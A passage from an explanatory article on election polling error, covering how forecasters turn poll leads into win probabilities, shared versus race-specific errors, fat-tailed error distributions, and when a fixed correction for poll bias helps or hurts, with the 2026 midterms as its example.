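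Frank's number was good, but probably partly because of luck. Undecided voters may have favored Democrats, but that can't explain why Republicans in the worst-polled races got a smaller share of the vote than their polls had shown. The definite voters in Morris's surveys were also already about as Democratic as the electorate, even without late deciders. Frank only briefly mentioned a better reason, that the same social pressure would affect who voted.

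The spread of results from one September survey is probably the best evidence of how hard the problem was. Pandey and colleagues report that Douglas Rivers, YouGov's chief scientist, found Democratic leads of 6 to 16 points depending on how he identified likely voters. He called the 16-point lead "almost certainly an overstatement". He was right, but Democrats won by about 14 points, so the 16-point estimate was much closer than the 6-point one.

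### How forecasts allow for an error in either direction

An election forecast turns polls into probabilities, so it has to include the chance that the polls miss in the same direction. Forecasters usually assume that this shared error has a mean of zero. Under this assumption, the polls may be wrong, but an error toward either party is equally likely.

In a Senate race where the Democrat leads by 3 points, the chance of a Democratic win is

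Φ(lead / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the polling average's error, and Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given value. The average shared error in Senate races between 1998 and 2014 was 4.2 points, which corresponds to a σ of about 5. The Democrat's lead divided by σ is then 0.6, and the chance of winning is 73%. If ten independent polls of 1,000 people had only random sampling error, σ would be about 1 point and the Democrat would be almost certain to win.

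| Assumption | Lead used | Democrat's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 3 | 99.9% |
| Shared error in either direction | 3 | 73% |
| The same, after subtracting 3 points | 0 | 50% |
| The same, after adding 3 points | 6 | 88% |

A forecaster who expects the polls to overstate Democrats by 3 points would give the Democrat a 50% chance of winning, while one who expects the opposite error would give the Democrat an 88% chance based on the same polls. The whole difference comes from a guess about the direction of the error.

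Forecasts must also allow for errors that affect many races at once. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post analysis that found an average systematic error of 2 points over 14 election cycles. Morris's average is 2.8. If these errors follow a normal curve centered on zero, their standard deviation is about 2.5 to 3.5 points. A forecaster might therefore use 3 points for the national error and 4 for the error specific to each race, which combine to give the 5 points used above.

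Whether polling errors are shared or independent matters most when a party needs to win several races. If Democrats lead by 3 points in each of four Senate races and the errors are independent, they have a 28% chance of winning all four and a 0.6% chance of losing them all. With the shared national error, these chances rise to about 40% and 4%, even though each race is as uncertain as before.

Forecasters often replace the normal curve with one that has wider tails, because very large misses happen more often than a normal curve predicts. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the chance of a miss of more than 15 points is 1 in 370 under a normal curve and about 1 in 85 under Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common alternative. Wider tails slightly lower the estimated chance that a candidate with a big lead will win.

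FiftyPlusOne adjusts and averages the polls, then feeds the averages into its forecast model. Morris, who built the model, says it simulates polling errors from their historical distribution and combines the polls with other information, such as past results and whether a candidate already holds the seat. By mid-September it gave Democrats a 97% chance of winning the House and a 65% chance of winning the Senate. They won both, but a single election can't show whether 65% was too low.

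Correcting for each pollster's usual lean doesn't remove the error they all share. If three firms regularly report Democratic leads of 6, 3 and 0 points in the same race, a model can treat the first as leaning 3 points Democratic and the third as leaning 3 points Republican. After correction, all three show a 3-point Democratic lead. If the Democrat wins by 8, all three are off by 5 points. A forecaster could instead measure each firm's lean against past election results, but that would assume the last error will repeat.

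Morris says that many forecasters made this kind of assumption in 2022, when they added support for Republicans to "unskew" the polls and ended up with worse predictions. A fixed correction can help if the error really does have a lasting direction, but the direction has to be fairly strong. If polls overstate Democrats by b points on average and a forecaster subtracts c points, the average squared error is

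σ² + (b − c)²

Subtracting a correction c reduces the average squared error only if the true average error b is more than half of c, so a 3-point correction helps only if the true average error is above +1.5. The average in the first table's series from 2016 to 2026 was +1.1, so a constant 3-point correction would have increased the average squared error. It would have helped in the three presidential elections, when the average was +3.5, and hurt in the three midterms, when it was −1.3. A forecaster for 2028 would have to decide whether the +3.5 average applies to presidential elections in general or only to those with Trump on the ballot.
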